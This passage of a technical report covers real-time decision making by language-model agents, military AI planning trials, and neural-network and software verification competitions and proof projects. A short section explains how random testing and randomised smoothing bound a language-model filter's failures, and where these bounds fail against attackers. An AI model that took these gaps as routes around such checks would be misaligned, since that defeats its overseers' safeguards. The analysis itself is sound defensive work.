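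Estimating these values also takes time, and choosing how to estimate them takes more. Russell and Wefald stop this regress by considering one computation at a time, as if the agent would act immediately after it. This can undervalue computations that are useful only together. If the drone would switch routes only after confirming that both halves of the second route are clear, neither check seems worthwhile on its own.

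### Scheduling several tasks on one processor

A drone's computer also has to detect obstacles and estimate its position while it plans. Liu and Layland analysed such workloads in *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment* (1973). Each of n tasks repeats at a fixed interval, has a known maximum running time, and must finish before it is due to run again. The processor always runs the waiting task with the shortest interval, interrupting any other task to do so. If the tasks together use no more than a fraction n(2^(1/n) − 1) of the processor's time, every task meets every deadline. The bound is 100% for one task, 83% for two and 78% for three, and it approaches 69% as n grows.

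Suppose that obstacle detection takes 10 milliseconds out of every 50, position estimation 20 out of every 100, and planning 60 out of every 200. Together they use 70% of the processor, which is below the bound, so they are guaranteed to meet their deadlines. If planning takes 100 milliseconds instead, the total rises to 90%. This is above the bound, but exceeding it doesn't mean a deadline will be missed. A closer calculation shows that the planner still finishes within 180 milliseconds, before its 200-millisecond deadline.

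The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the worst-case execution times that engineers supply. The longest time in a thousand test runs may not be the worst case, since cache misses could make a later run slower. No tool can compute the worst case for every program, because that would solve the halting problem. Programmers of real-time software therefore put a limit on every loop. A language model does a similar amount of computation for each token, or piece of text, that it generates, but it may reason for 200 tokens or 20,000 before it answers. Engineers can cap the number of tokens, but then the model may reach the cap before it has chosen an action.

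### Language models in games that do not wait

Most benchmarks for language-model agents pause the environment while the model reasons. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested agents without this pause in three simple games about crossing a road, steering a growing snake and cooking with a partner. The game advanced each time the model had generated a fixed number of tokens. If the model had not chosen an action by then, the game used a default, such as continuing straight ahead. Each agent played 32 times under each condition, and scores ran from 0 to 1.

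A planning agent that used DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 averaged 0.92 when it had 32,000 tokens per move and 0.05 when it had 4,000. It often finished a sensible plan for a situation that no longer existed. For example, it steered the snake into a wall because the snake had moved while it was planning. A reactive agent, built on the non-reasoning model DeepSeek V3, answered within every move, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. When R1's reasoning was capped so that it could react in time, it scored only 0.01 against V3's 0.39, mostly because the cut-off reasoning contained no usable action.

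Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, separated late decisions from wrong ones. They trained versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on similar games, then tested them on a task left out of training, in which a frog crosses a road and comes back. One version, trained in games that waited for it, lost every game by failing to act in time when given 50 tokens per move. A second version had trained with a cap that forced it to act within every move. It was never late, but lost 76% of its games through bad moves.

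Both papers count time in tokens, which makes the results independent of hardware but leaves out network delays and slow sensors. Wen and colleagues repeated their comparison on a real clock with six minutes per move, and the planning agent again scored between 0 and 0.12. A drone would have much less time to decide. Newer models and chips are faster, but a planning agent will still act on outdated plans if its surroundings change quickly enough.

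### Trading accuracy for speed

Engineers can also get faster answers by choosing a smaller model or storing its numbers less precisely. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on Qwen2.5 models in a simulated stock market and in the video game *Street Fighter*. In the market, where faster traders got better prices, a model with 14 billion parameters earned 17.2% in a day when it took 1.3 seconds per decision, and 26.5% when lower precision cut this to 0.71 seconds. Reducing precision further, to reach 0.62 seconds, halved the profit, and at 0.56 seconds the output was useless. A model with 7 billion parameters answered in 0.39 seconds and lost 13%.

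In *Street Fighter*, the best model took about 0.2 seconds per decision. The game accepts only about five actions a second, so answering faster brought no benefit. A model with 3 billion parameters, compressed to take 0.200 seconds per decision, won 80% of its matches against its uncompressed version. When it was compressed further, to 0.178 seconds, it won only 12.5%.

The large drops are more convincing than the exact optimum. Each pair of models played only 40 matches, so the difference between win rates of 72.5% and 80% in the same series is three wins. The trading results come from two stocks on one turbulent day, 5 August 2024, and from a pricing rule the researchers wrote.

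Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, measure the cost of delay more directly. They consider software that keeps applying its latest decision until a newer one arrives, such as a call recorder that must pause while a customer reads out card details. Their score is the share of time for which the decision in force is correct. Suppose that the correct decision changes every six seconds, so there are K = 20 correct decisions over H = 120 seconds. A model that is always right but takes L = 2 seconds scores

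1 − KL/H = 1 − (20 × 2)/120 = 67%.

If the correct decision changed every three seconds, the same model would score 33%. A model that takes 0.2 seconds and is right 80% of the time would score about 77% in the case where the decision changes more slowly, if its mistakes are unrelated to timing.

Lin and Wang tested models on eight scripted scenarios about debugging software, assembling products, handling support calls and controlling a presentation. They averaged the scores over update intervals from half a second to eight seconds, giving each doubling of the interval equal weight. The table shows averages over three runs. Astra, Terra and Luna are OpenAI models, and Jev is a commercial model built for quick decisions.

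| Model and reasoning effort | Median response time | Accuracy if time is ignored | Share of time with a correct decision in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 2.35 s | 99.9% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 2.13 s | 95.8% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, none | 1.36 s | 81.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 2.44 s | 89.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | 1.31 s | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Jev | 0.23 s | 62.4% | 58.5% |

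Astra almost never made a mistake but had an outdated decision in force nearly half the time, while Jev was rarely late but often wrong. The ranking depends heavily on how fast the world changes. With updates every eight seconds, Astra had the highest score of the six, at 87.5%. Leaving out intervals below one second puts both Astra and Terra ahead of Jev. The scenarios are synthetic, and the response times include the network delay from one location.

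### Whether more reasoning improves decisions

When there is no time limit, these results support the common view that a model decides better if it reasons for longer. Without reasoning, Luna's untimed accuracy fell by more than half, and the version of Qwen trained in games that wait for each move made no bad moves in the frog test. Under a time limit, more reasoning does not always improve decisions. The clearest evidence is the planning agent's fall from 0.92 to 0.05. Terra's gain from dropping its reasoning is much weaker evidence, because the 3.4-point difference is about as large as the variation between runs. Luna did worse without reasoning even when timed.

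Reasoning can still help agents under time pressure. Schneider and colleagues trained another version of Qwen in games that kept moving and sent it new observations while it reasoned. The games sped up gradually during training. With 50 tokens per move, this version won 69% of the frog games, against 24% for the version with a fixed cap. On the tasks used in training, it also beat a version that never reasoned by an average of 33 percentage points. The stopping rule can explain both results, since a little reasoning may be worth the delay when a lot is not. The model seems to have learned something like this rule in training, without being given a performance profile.

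The gains from each part of the training suggest why it worked. In the snake game, again with 50 tokens per move, training on a running clock raised the score on familiar tasks from 0.02 to 0.55. Adding observations during reasoning raised it to 0.60, and gradually increasing the speed raised it to 0.85. On the unfamiliar snake task, the gradual speed increase added only three points. The training also needs an environment that can be slowed down, which is possible for a game but not for a real tunnel with falling rock.

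Another remedy is to run a fast and a slow model side by side. Wen and colleagues let a reactive model read the unfinished reasoning of a planning model. The pair scored 0.58 under the strongest time pressure, compared with 0.05 for the planning model alone, and the two did about equally well with ample time. When Schneider and colleagues tried the same design with their small model and much shorter moves, it earned only 18% of the available reward on unfamiliar tasks. They attribute this to the underlying model, which had never been trained under time limits.

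The best result in Lin and Wang's scenarios came from a fast model, Perplexity Decider, with Astra correcting its answers. The pair had a correct decision in force 69.5% of the time, compared with 63.4% for Perplexity Decider alone. The software needs a rule to stop late corrections from overwriting answers to newer situations. When Terra corrected Jev at one-second intervals, allowing such overwrites lowered the score from 56.7% to 49.4%. Lin and Wang calculated these scores by combining separate recordings, so they did not test whether two models would slow each other down on shared hardware.

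### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has compared machine planning with human planning in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The first took place in Las Vegas in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports that early data from a follow-on event in May 2026 showed faster decisions, though the Air Force was still analysing the data.

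In the second experiment, participants had to produce courses of action, which are detailed plans for striking given targets with given aircraft and weapons. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that human staff produced three in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. The article calculates a 400-fold difference in time per plan, but the difference would be 120-fold for a commander who waits for the whole set. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that the programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, spoke of recommendations that came 16 times faster. These figures evidently measure different things, and the 400-fold and 120-fold figures leave out the time a person needs to check the plans.

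Some of the plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather, and that for the foreseeable future people would have to check the plans. He attributed the errors partly to the teams having two weeks to write their software. *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, from The War Zone, contrasts his caution with the enthusiasm of an Air Force press release. The Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as human staff. It adds that one algorithm's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and that a single adjustment would have raised that figure above 90%.

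Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of the 300 would be invalid, and a person who spent 30 seconds on each of the 300 would need two and a half hours to check them. The tools ranked their recommendations, so a commander could look only at the top few, but software that leaves out the weather when it makes a plan may also leave it out when it ranks that plan.

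The third experiment gave better results. Six industry teams and one Air Force team built tools for American, Canadian and British operators. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the tools produced plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the human plans. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts these results with the subtle errors in earlier tests. The simulation did not fully include weather, the source of Claude's example, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand.

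The 97% also describes only the best tool. Henley gives no figures for the others, and does not say how many plans the Air Force assessed or who judged them. The best of several tools can score well above the typical one by chance alone. For example, if seven equally good tools each made 30 plans, and every plan had a 90% chance of being viable, the best tool would score at least 29 out of 30 about three-quarters of the time. Readers need the same details for the human figure, because 48% could reflect poor planning, a very hard scenario or strict judges.

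## What verification tools prove in competitions

NP-completeness rules out a verifier that is fast on every ReLU network, but engineers also need to know how verifiers perform on the networks they build. Annual competitions provide good evidence because their organisers run many tools on the same problems under the same time limits and publish both right and wrong answers.

### How a neural-network verifier works

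Each problem consists of a network, a range for each input, and a condition that the outputs must meet. For example, every pixel of an image may change slightly, and the network must still give the image the right label. The tool has to prove that the condition holds for every combination of inputs in these ranges, or find a combination that violates it.

Many tools look for a violation first because this takes less computation. They try inputs from the permitted range and adjust them step by step to bring the output closer to breaking the condition. If they find no violation, they calculate bounds on the output.

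A tiny network that computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) outputs the absolute value of x, so y is never more than 1 when x is between −1 and 1.

Interval bounds track the lowest and highest value of each unit separately. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is sound but loose because it ignores that the two ReLUs share an input. The first reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1, so they cannot both reach 1 at once.

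Linear bounds keep this connection. If a ReLU's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the ReLU never rises above the straight line between its endpoints:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the example, ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x and gives the exact upper bound, y ≤ 1. For a lower bound, the tool can use ReLU(z) ≥ αz with any α between 0 and 1. With α = 1 for the first ReLU and α = 0 for the second, it proves only that y ≥ x, which gives a lower bound of −1. With α = ½ for both, it proves the exact bound, y ≥ 0. Modern verifiers search for good values of α with the same kind of gradient method that trains networks.

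The tool can also split the problem at x = 0. In the upper half, the first ReLU equals x and the second is zero, so y is at most 1. The lower half gives the same bound. Splitting doesn't improve the result here because the linear bound was already exact, but it helps with the network w = ReLU(2x) − 2ReLU(x), which is always zero.

| Method | Upper bound on y | Upper bound on w |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 2 |
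| Linear bounds | 1 | 1 |
| Splitting at zero | 1 in each half | 0 in each half |
| True maximum | 1 | 0 |

If the specification requires w to stay below ½, a tool that never splits has to return "unknown". Branch and bound automates the splitting:

1. The tool computes linear bounds and stops if they prove the condition.
2. Otherwise it picks an undecided neuron, meaning one whose input could be positive or negative, and treats the two possibilities as separate cases.
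3. It computes new bounds for each case and discards the cases in which the condition holds.
4. It repeats this until no cases remain, it finds a violation, or time runs out.

Splitting k undecided neurons can produce 2^k cases, or about a billion for k = 30. The tool usually checks far fewer, because one split can tighten the bounds enough to decide other neurons, and discarding a case also discards all its subcases.

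### Rules and results of VNN-COMP 2026

The main competition for these tools is VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 30 scored benchmarks. The regular track had 3,373 problems from the 24 benchmarks that at least half the participants voted for. The other six benchmarks formed an extended track of 245 problems.

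The organisers ran every tool on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Ten of the 13 tools used a machine with 32 virtual processors and one graphics processor with 24 GB of memory, which is modest for machine learning. In the regular track, the average time limit per problem ranged from 20 seconds for the sentence classifiers to 20 minutes for the largest image classifier.

Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and nothing for "unknown", and lost 150 for a wrong answer. A tool that guesses therefore gains points only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. The organisers then rescaled each benchmark so that the best tool on it scored 100. The table shows the top five tools in the regular track and two simpler ones.

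| Place | Tool | Score out of 2,400 | Problems solved | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 93.8% | 1 |
| 2 | vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 92.1% | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 79.4% | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 78.2% | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 59.0% | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 46.0% | 14 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 16.6% | 2 |

α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, also solved all 245 problems in the extended track. It had already won the year before, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report.

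The 93.8% share of problems that α,β-CROWN solved depends heavily on the mix of problems. Almost a third of the regular track, 1,080 problems, involves sentence classifiers with only 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. Without them, its share falls to 90.9%. Of the 209 problems it left unsolved, 199 come from six benchmarks of image classifiers. Teams also know the benchmarks in advance and can tune their tools to each one, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 in the regular track. An engineer with a new kind of network should expect the tool to solve a smaller share, at least at first. The organisers list reducing this tuning among their ideas for future editions.

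SuperSimple is a baseline tool that searches for violations and computes linear bounds but never splits a problem into smaller ones, so its results show how much branch and bound contributes. One benchmark has 186 problems about ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. SuperSimple found 38 of the 47 violations but only 54 of the 139 proofs, while each of the top three tools solved all 186 problems. Simple methods are thus much better at finding errors than at proving there are none.

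Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allow up to 2^300 on/off patterns. When researchers first tried to verify properties of these networks, some runs took days and others never finished. α,β-CROWN now solves many of the same properties in about two seconds, so the number of patterns is a poor predictor of how long verification takes.

### Why parameter count misleads

The number of parameters does not predict difficulty well either.

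| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

The lattice networks are easy to verify for their size because they have only two inputs. A tool can cut the square of possible inputs into 100 × 100 small squares and check each one, since few neurons are undecided in such a small region. Cutting each of a transformer's 3,072 inputs in half once would produce about 10^925 regions.

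Allowing a larger change to the image can also leave more neurons undecided. Suppose a neuron's input is 0.3 for the original image, and its weights on the pixels add up to 50 in absolute value. If each pixel may change by 1/255, the input can move by at most 0.20, so it stays positive and the neuron is decided. If each pixel may change by 2/255, the input can move by up to 0.39, so it could turn negative and the neuron is undecided. VGG-16 has by far the most parameters in the table, but some of its 18 problems allow a change to only one pixel. Proofs for these one-pixel problems do not show that tools can handle large changes to large networks.

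Architecture also matters because transformers use curved operations, which linear bounds fit less closely than they fit a ReLU. The competition's transformers are already simplified, with two or three layers and a replacement for the usual normalisation step. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

Networks can be trained to be easier to verify, but this usually makes them less accurate. One benchmark uses image classifiers trained so that tools can certify them. On the CIFAR-10 image set, one of these networks labels 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of test images, α,β-CROWN can also prove that the label stays correct under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel. For a network of the same design trained for changes of 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. Even with this training, 5% of 60,000 verification runs on six such networks had not finished after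 1,000 seconds.

### False proofs and rounding errors

A claimed violation is easy to check, but VNN-COMP does not yet require tools to produce proofs that others can check. The organisers do not know the right answer to most problems in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply an input that demonstrates it. A valid input shows that the other tool's proof is wrong. If no tool finds a violation, a tool gets the same 10 points for a false proof as for a true one.

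On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported that the property held in all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may have found a much better method for transformers, but it came tenth overall, gave seven wrong answers on another benchmark of 72 problems, and proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 problems, against 127 for α,β-CROWN. The transformer benchmark's designers had removed most images for which they could find a violation, and they warn that the remaining problems may not expose unsound verifiers.

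SobolBox is unsound by design. It searches for the most extreme outputs it can find and reports a property as proven if they satisfy it, without ruling out worse ones. It received full marks on the lattice networks. On a benchmark of image generators, it gave two wrong answers but was credited with nine proofs, while no other tool had more than eight.

Two benchmarks test soundness more directly. One encodes random 3-SAT formulas as ReLU networks, so the designer knows every answer. The encoding uses the same idea as the proof that verification is NP-complete, but the formulas have at most 100 variables, and four tools solved all 100 problems. The other benchmark contains deliberately hidden violations. α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer on this benchmark, although the tool's team had designed it.

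The published counts of wrong answers include both false proofs and claimed violations that lacked valid evidence. A last-minute bug in Agate, a new tool, invalidated the violations it reported and contributed to 955 penalties. NeuralSAT answered 963 of the sentence-classifier problems correctly, but 86 wrong answers reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. Without those penalties, it would have finished third by about one point.

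Rounding makes some verification results ambiguous. Many verifiers use exact real arithmetic to model a network, but the computer running it rounds after every operation. In common 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A proof based on exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the network as it runs, and two programs that add the same numbers in a different order may give different results.

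Earlier competitions accepted violations that met the specification's conditions only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for finding a violation of a slightly different one. In 2026, the input submitted to show a violation had to lie exactly within the permitted range, and the organisers ran it through one fixed version of standard software. If the output missed the violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not count the result against another tool's proof. Using one software version makes the scoring repeatable but does not show what happens on other hardware. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

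### A verifier written with Claude Code

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built vibecheck, the runner-up, in two months with Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The tool combines published techniques with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that they describe as "maybe new". It received no penalties and solved almost as many problems as α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of research.

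This is strong evidence that an AI model can write a competitive verifier under expert direction, but weaker evidence that it could do so under a novice's, because Bak has built verifiers for years and helps organise the competition. The lack of penalties is also stronger evidence for vibecheck's 1,161 violations than for its 1,947 proofs, because the organisers checked the violations but could test the proofs only by comparison with other tools.

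### Controllers that act repeatedly

VNN-COMP problems mostly concern a single pass through a network. When a network controls a machine, each output changes the machine's state, which becomes part of the network's next input. To verify the whole loop, a tool starts with a set of possible states and calculates a set that contains every state the machine could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. Each calculation overestimates the set slightly. If the overestimate widens the set by 5% per step, the set is more than 11 times too wide after 50 steps, and it may include crashes that the controller would never cause.

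*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition for such systems, with four tools, 12 benchmarks and no ranking. One of the tools, CORA from the Technical University of Munich, proved the required property in 14 of 23 cases, found a violation in seven and reached no answer in two. One of the proofs, which took CORA 33 seconds, showed that a simulated drone with 12 state variables would reach its target altitude and stay there during five seconds of flight.

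Some of these proofs cover less than the original problem. For a cart that balances a pole, CORA succeeded only after its developers shrank the range of starting values to 40% in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of the original volume. In a benchmark based on aircraft collision avoidance, a pilot can respond to each advisory with several accelerations. CORA checked two fixed rules for choosing among them, so its proofs do not cover every possible response. CORA also failed to verify a spacecraft docking controller that looked stable in simulation, because the calculated set of states grew too large.

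Training also made a large difference to verification time. In one benchmark, a robot has to pass an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the standard way, but 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. Engineers may therefore gain more from designing controllers that are easy to verify than from waiting for a faster tool.

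### C and Java programs

Most of the code in an autonomous system is ordinary software, for which verification is more mature. Beyer and Strejček's *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* describes a competition that evaluated 61 verifiers for C and 11 for Java. It had 36,402 problems about C programs and 1,731 about Java programs. A typical problem is to prove that a program never reaches an error, never accesses invalid memory, or always stops. The problems include Linux device drivers and 836 problems based on a security module from Intel, up from 146 the year before. Each run may use up to 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory.

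A tool gains two points for a correct proof and loses 32 for a false one. It gains one point for correctly reporting an error and loses 16 for a false alarm. These penalties work better than those in VNN-COMP because every problem comes with an expected answer, so the organisers can catch a false proof even if no other tool gives a different answer.

For many problems, a verifier must also give a witness, which is evidence for its answer that a separate program can check. For a correct program, this is usually a list of facts that hold at particular points in the program. In the earlier example of two counters raised and lowered together, the witness would be that the counters are always equal. The checker only has to confirm that this is true at the start, that each step preserves it, and that it implies the final result. In 2026, the organisers cut the time limit for checking such witnesses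 from 15 minutes to five, to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original problem was to solve.

Beyer and Strejček say that witness formats still have large gaps. The competition does not support correctness witnesses for memory safety or the absence of data races, which occur when parallel parts of a program access the same memory without coordination. It also does not support them for error-reachability problems in its array and floating-point categories. Control software often uses parallel code, arrays and floating-point numbers. Without a witness, users have to trust the verifier itself, as they do when verifying neural networks.

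### Probabilistic bounds for language models

None of the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues describe contains a model that generates text. The sentence classifiers come closest. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies the embedding. The designers generated variations of each sentence and drew a box around their embeddings. A proof covers every point in the box, but not the language model that produced the embeddings. The embedding of a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and a violation inside the box may not correspond to any real sentence.

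For a whole language model, testers can instead calculate a statistical bound. They choose a distribution of prompts, draw some at random, and count how often the model's answer breaks a rule. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 1,000 tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that p is below 0.3%. To be equally confident that p is below one in a million, they would need about three million tests without a failure. The calculation uses only the model's answers, so it works for models of any size and for models whose weights are secret.

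The bound holds only for new prompts from the same distribution, given to the same version of the model with the same settings. It does not cover an attacker, who picks the worst prompt instead of a random one. If a phrase triggers a failure but appears in only one prompt in a billion, 1,000 random tests will almost certainly miss it. If the grader overlooks half of all failures, the bound doubles to 0.6%. For an agent that makes 100 calls to the model, a failure rate of 0.3% per call could mean a failure rate of up to 30% per task. That estimate assumes that the calls resemble the tested prompts, which is doubtful once the agent has made an unusual mistake.

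Conformal prediction applies similar reasoning to the size of an error. If engineers measure a network's error on 999 random inputs, the error on a new input from the same distribution has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the 990th smallest of those measurements. Two VNN-COMP tools, NNV and its successor n2v, offer this method. NNV's developers say it scales better to large networks but provides only probabilistic guarantees.

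Randomised smoothing can guarantee a model's output against an attacker who makes only limited changes to the input. Suppose a filter for dangerous prompts reads many copies of each prompt, in which each word has a 20% chance of remaining, and takes the majority verdict. If an attacker replaces two words, the chance that a copy contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.8² = 36%, and the other copies are unaffected. If the filter flagged 90% of copies before the attack, it must still flag at least 54%, so replacing any two words cannot reverse the verdict. With three replacements, the guaranteed share drops to 41%, which is no longer a majority, so the guarantee fails.

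Testers have to estimate the 90% from random copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty. It also doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole prompt. A filter that reads only a fifth of the words will probably make more mistakes on ordinary prompts.

### Whether the results carry over to real use

Competitions measure whether a tool can prove a given property, not whether the property matters. One VNN-COMP benchmark concerns indoor robots that must recognise objects when their camera moves. The movements in its examples are about a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than the vibration of a flying drone. A power grid benchmark allows changes that, as its designers acknowledge, do not exactly match physical laws. Image benchmarks usually let each pixel vary independently by a small amount. This is easy to specify, but dust on a lens or a fallen rock changes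 an image in quite different ways.

The results also do not carry over to frontier language models. DeepSeek V3, the non-reasoning model in the game experiments, has 671 billion parameters, almost 5,000 times as many as VGG-16. Parameter count alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify, as the lattice networks show, but language models also have the features that make verification hard. They are transformers with many layers and long inputs, and they generate each token with another pass through the network, using their earlier output as input. The slack in the bounds can therefore build up as it does for a controller.

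A faster verifier would still need a precise condition on the output, and nobody has one for "give good advice" or "do not mislead the user". When a model writes a program, engineers can sometimes specify what the program must do and verify the program instead of the model.

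## Reports from large proof projects

The tools in these competitions must find a proof on their own within minutes. When software is too complicated for that, people can write a machine-checked proof, in which a program confirms each step. Several teams have done this for software in real use, and their reports show how much work it takes and what happens to the proof when the software changes.

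### How people prove a program correct

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. If a drone ran its flight control and its camera software on such a kernel, the kernel would have to stop a fault in one from corrupting the other. The team's own report, *seL4*, first published in 2009, describes the kernel at three levels:

1. The abstract specification describes what the kernel does. For example, when the processor is free, the kernel may pick any program that is ready to run.
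2. The executable specification describes how it does this, by taking the next program from a set of priority queues.
3. The C code implements the queues with pointers and arrays.

The team proved that each level refines the one above, which means that the lower level does only what the upper one allows. They first defined when a state of one level matches a state of the other, for example when the queues hold exactly the programs that are ready to run. They then showed that every step of the lower level from a matching state has a counterpart in the upper level, and that the two steps end in matching states. The levels therefore continue to match however long the kernel runs.

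Such a proof covers every input, which testing can rarely do. One example in the report is a program that divides x by y if x is less than y, and y by x otherwise. Tests with (4, 2) and (8, 16) run every line without a fault, but x = 0 and y = −1 make the program divide by zero.

The seL4 proof has about 200,000 lines, but nobody has to read them all to trust it. The team used Isabelle, a proof assistant with large programs that help people find proof steps. Only a small core of Isabelle can accept a theorem, and only by applying basic logical rules. A bug elsewhere in Isabelle can waste the user's time but cannot make the core accept a false theorem. Anyone who distrusts the core could write an independent checker in a few hundred lines, according to the report.

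People still have to trust the specification and the assumptions. The team assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and the 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. Another project, the C compiler CompCert, removes the need to trust an ordinary compiler. It has a machine-checked proof that safety properties proved for the source code also hold for the compiled code, as Leroy explains in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*.

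### What the proofs cost

seL4 has 8,700 lines of C. Donaldson puts its refinement proofs at about 165,000 lines, or 19 for each line of C. The proof took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The specification, prototype and C code together took only two and a half. The team estimated that a second kernel of this kind would take eight person-years including its proof, about twice as much as one built without a proof.

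CompCert needed less proof for its size. Donaldson counts 32,000 lines of proof for 6,000 lines of compiler. The project kept growing. Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, reports 50,000 lines of program and proof and four person-years of work, while lecture slides from the Hasp Project, *Formal Verification of Compilers*, report about 100,000 lines and six person-years by 2018. Donaldson also cites a study of seL4 and other large proofs which suggests that proof length grows with the square of statement length. If so, a statement ten times as long needs a proof a hundred times as long, which is a strong reason to verify a minimal kernel rather than a whole operating system.

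The seL4 team found 160 bugs while proving that the C code matched the executable specification. Testing, early use and automatic code analysis had found only 16 of these. Many were simple slips, such as typing errors, but could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

### When verified software changes

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that verification could not keep up with changes to programs. A determined researcher might spend two or three years verifying an important program if it stayed the same, but people constantly modify real programs. They saw no reason to expect a modified version to be any easier to verify than the original.

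The seL4 team recorded what several kinds of change cost them.

| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations | Small | Low, roughly in proportion to the change |
| A call that combines several existing calls | One day to design and write | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, address spaces and memory tables | 37% more code in the prototype | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
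| A faster way for programs to call one another | Less than 5% of the code | About one person-year |

The last change took so much work because it violated invariants, which are facts that the rest of the proof relied on at every step. Even so, the repair took only 17% of the original proof effort. DeMillo and his colleagues were therefore too pessimistic in the case of seL4, where repairing a proof always took much less work than starting again. But their objection still matters for software that changes often, because a small edit can require a year of work. A team that updates its drone's software every month would not have time to repair the proof after many such edits.

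Amazon's engineers had a related problem, although their proofs were more automated. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys et al., 2025) describes how they replaced the software that decides whether each request to Amazon's cloud is allowed. It handles about a billion requests a second. They wrote the new version in Dafny, a language in which programmers supply the program, the specification and some hints, and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. The result had 2,751 lines of implementation and 11,570 lines of specification and proof.

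Solvers of this kind can fail after an irrelevant edit, as Donaldson noted, because they use rules of thumb to choose which facts to combine. As the project grew, most changes broke at least one proof, and repairs delayed deployment by up to 14 days. The engineers responded by running all proofs in one fixed environment and testing each with different random solver settings to find the fragile ones. They then had to give up some automation to make the proofs last, so they rewrote the worst ones to spell out more steps and hide irrelevant definitions from the solver. In the part that handles text, the proofs grew from 300 lines to 1,100, but the number of fragile proof tasks in the project fell from 41 to 4.

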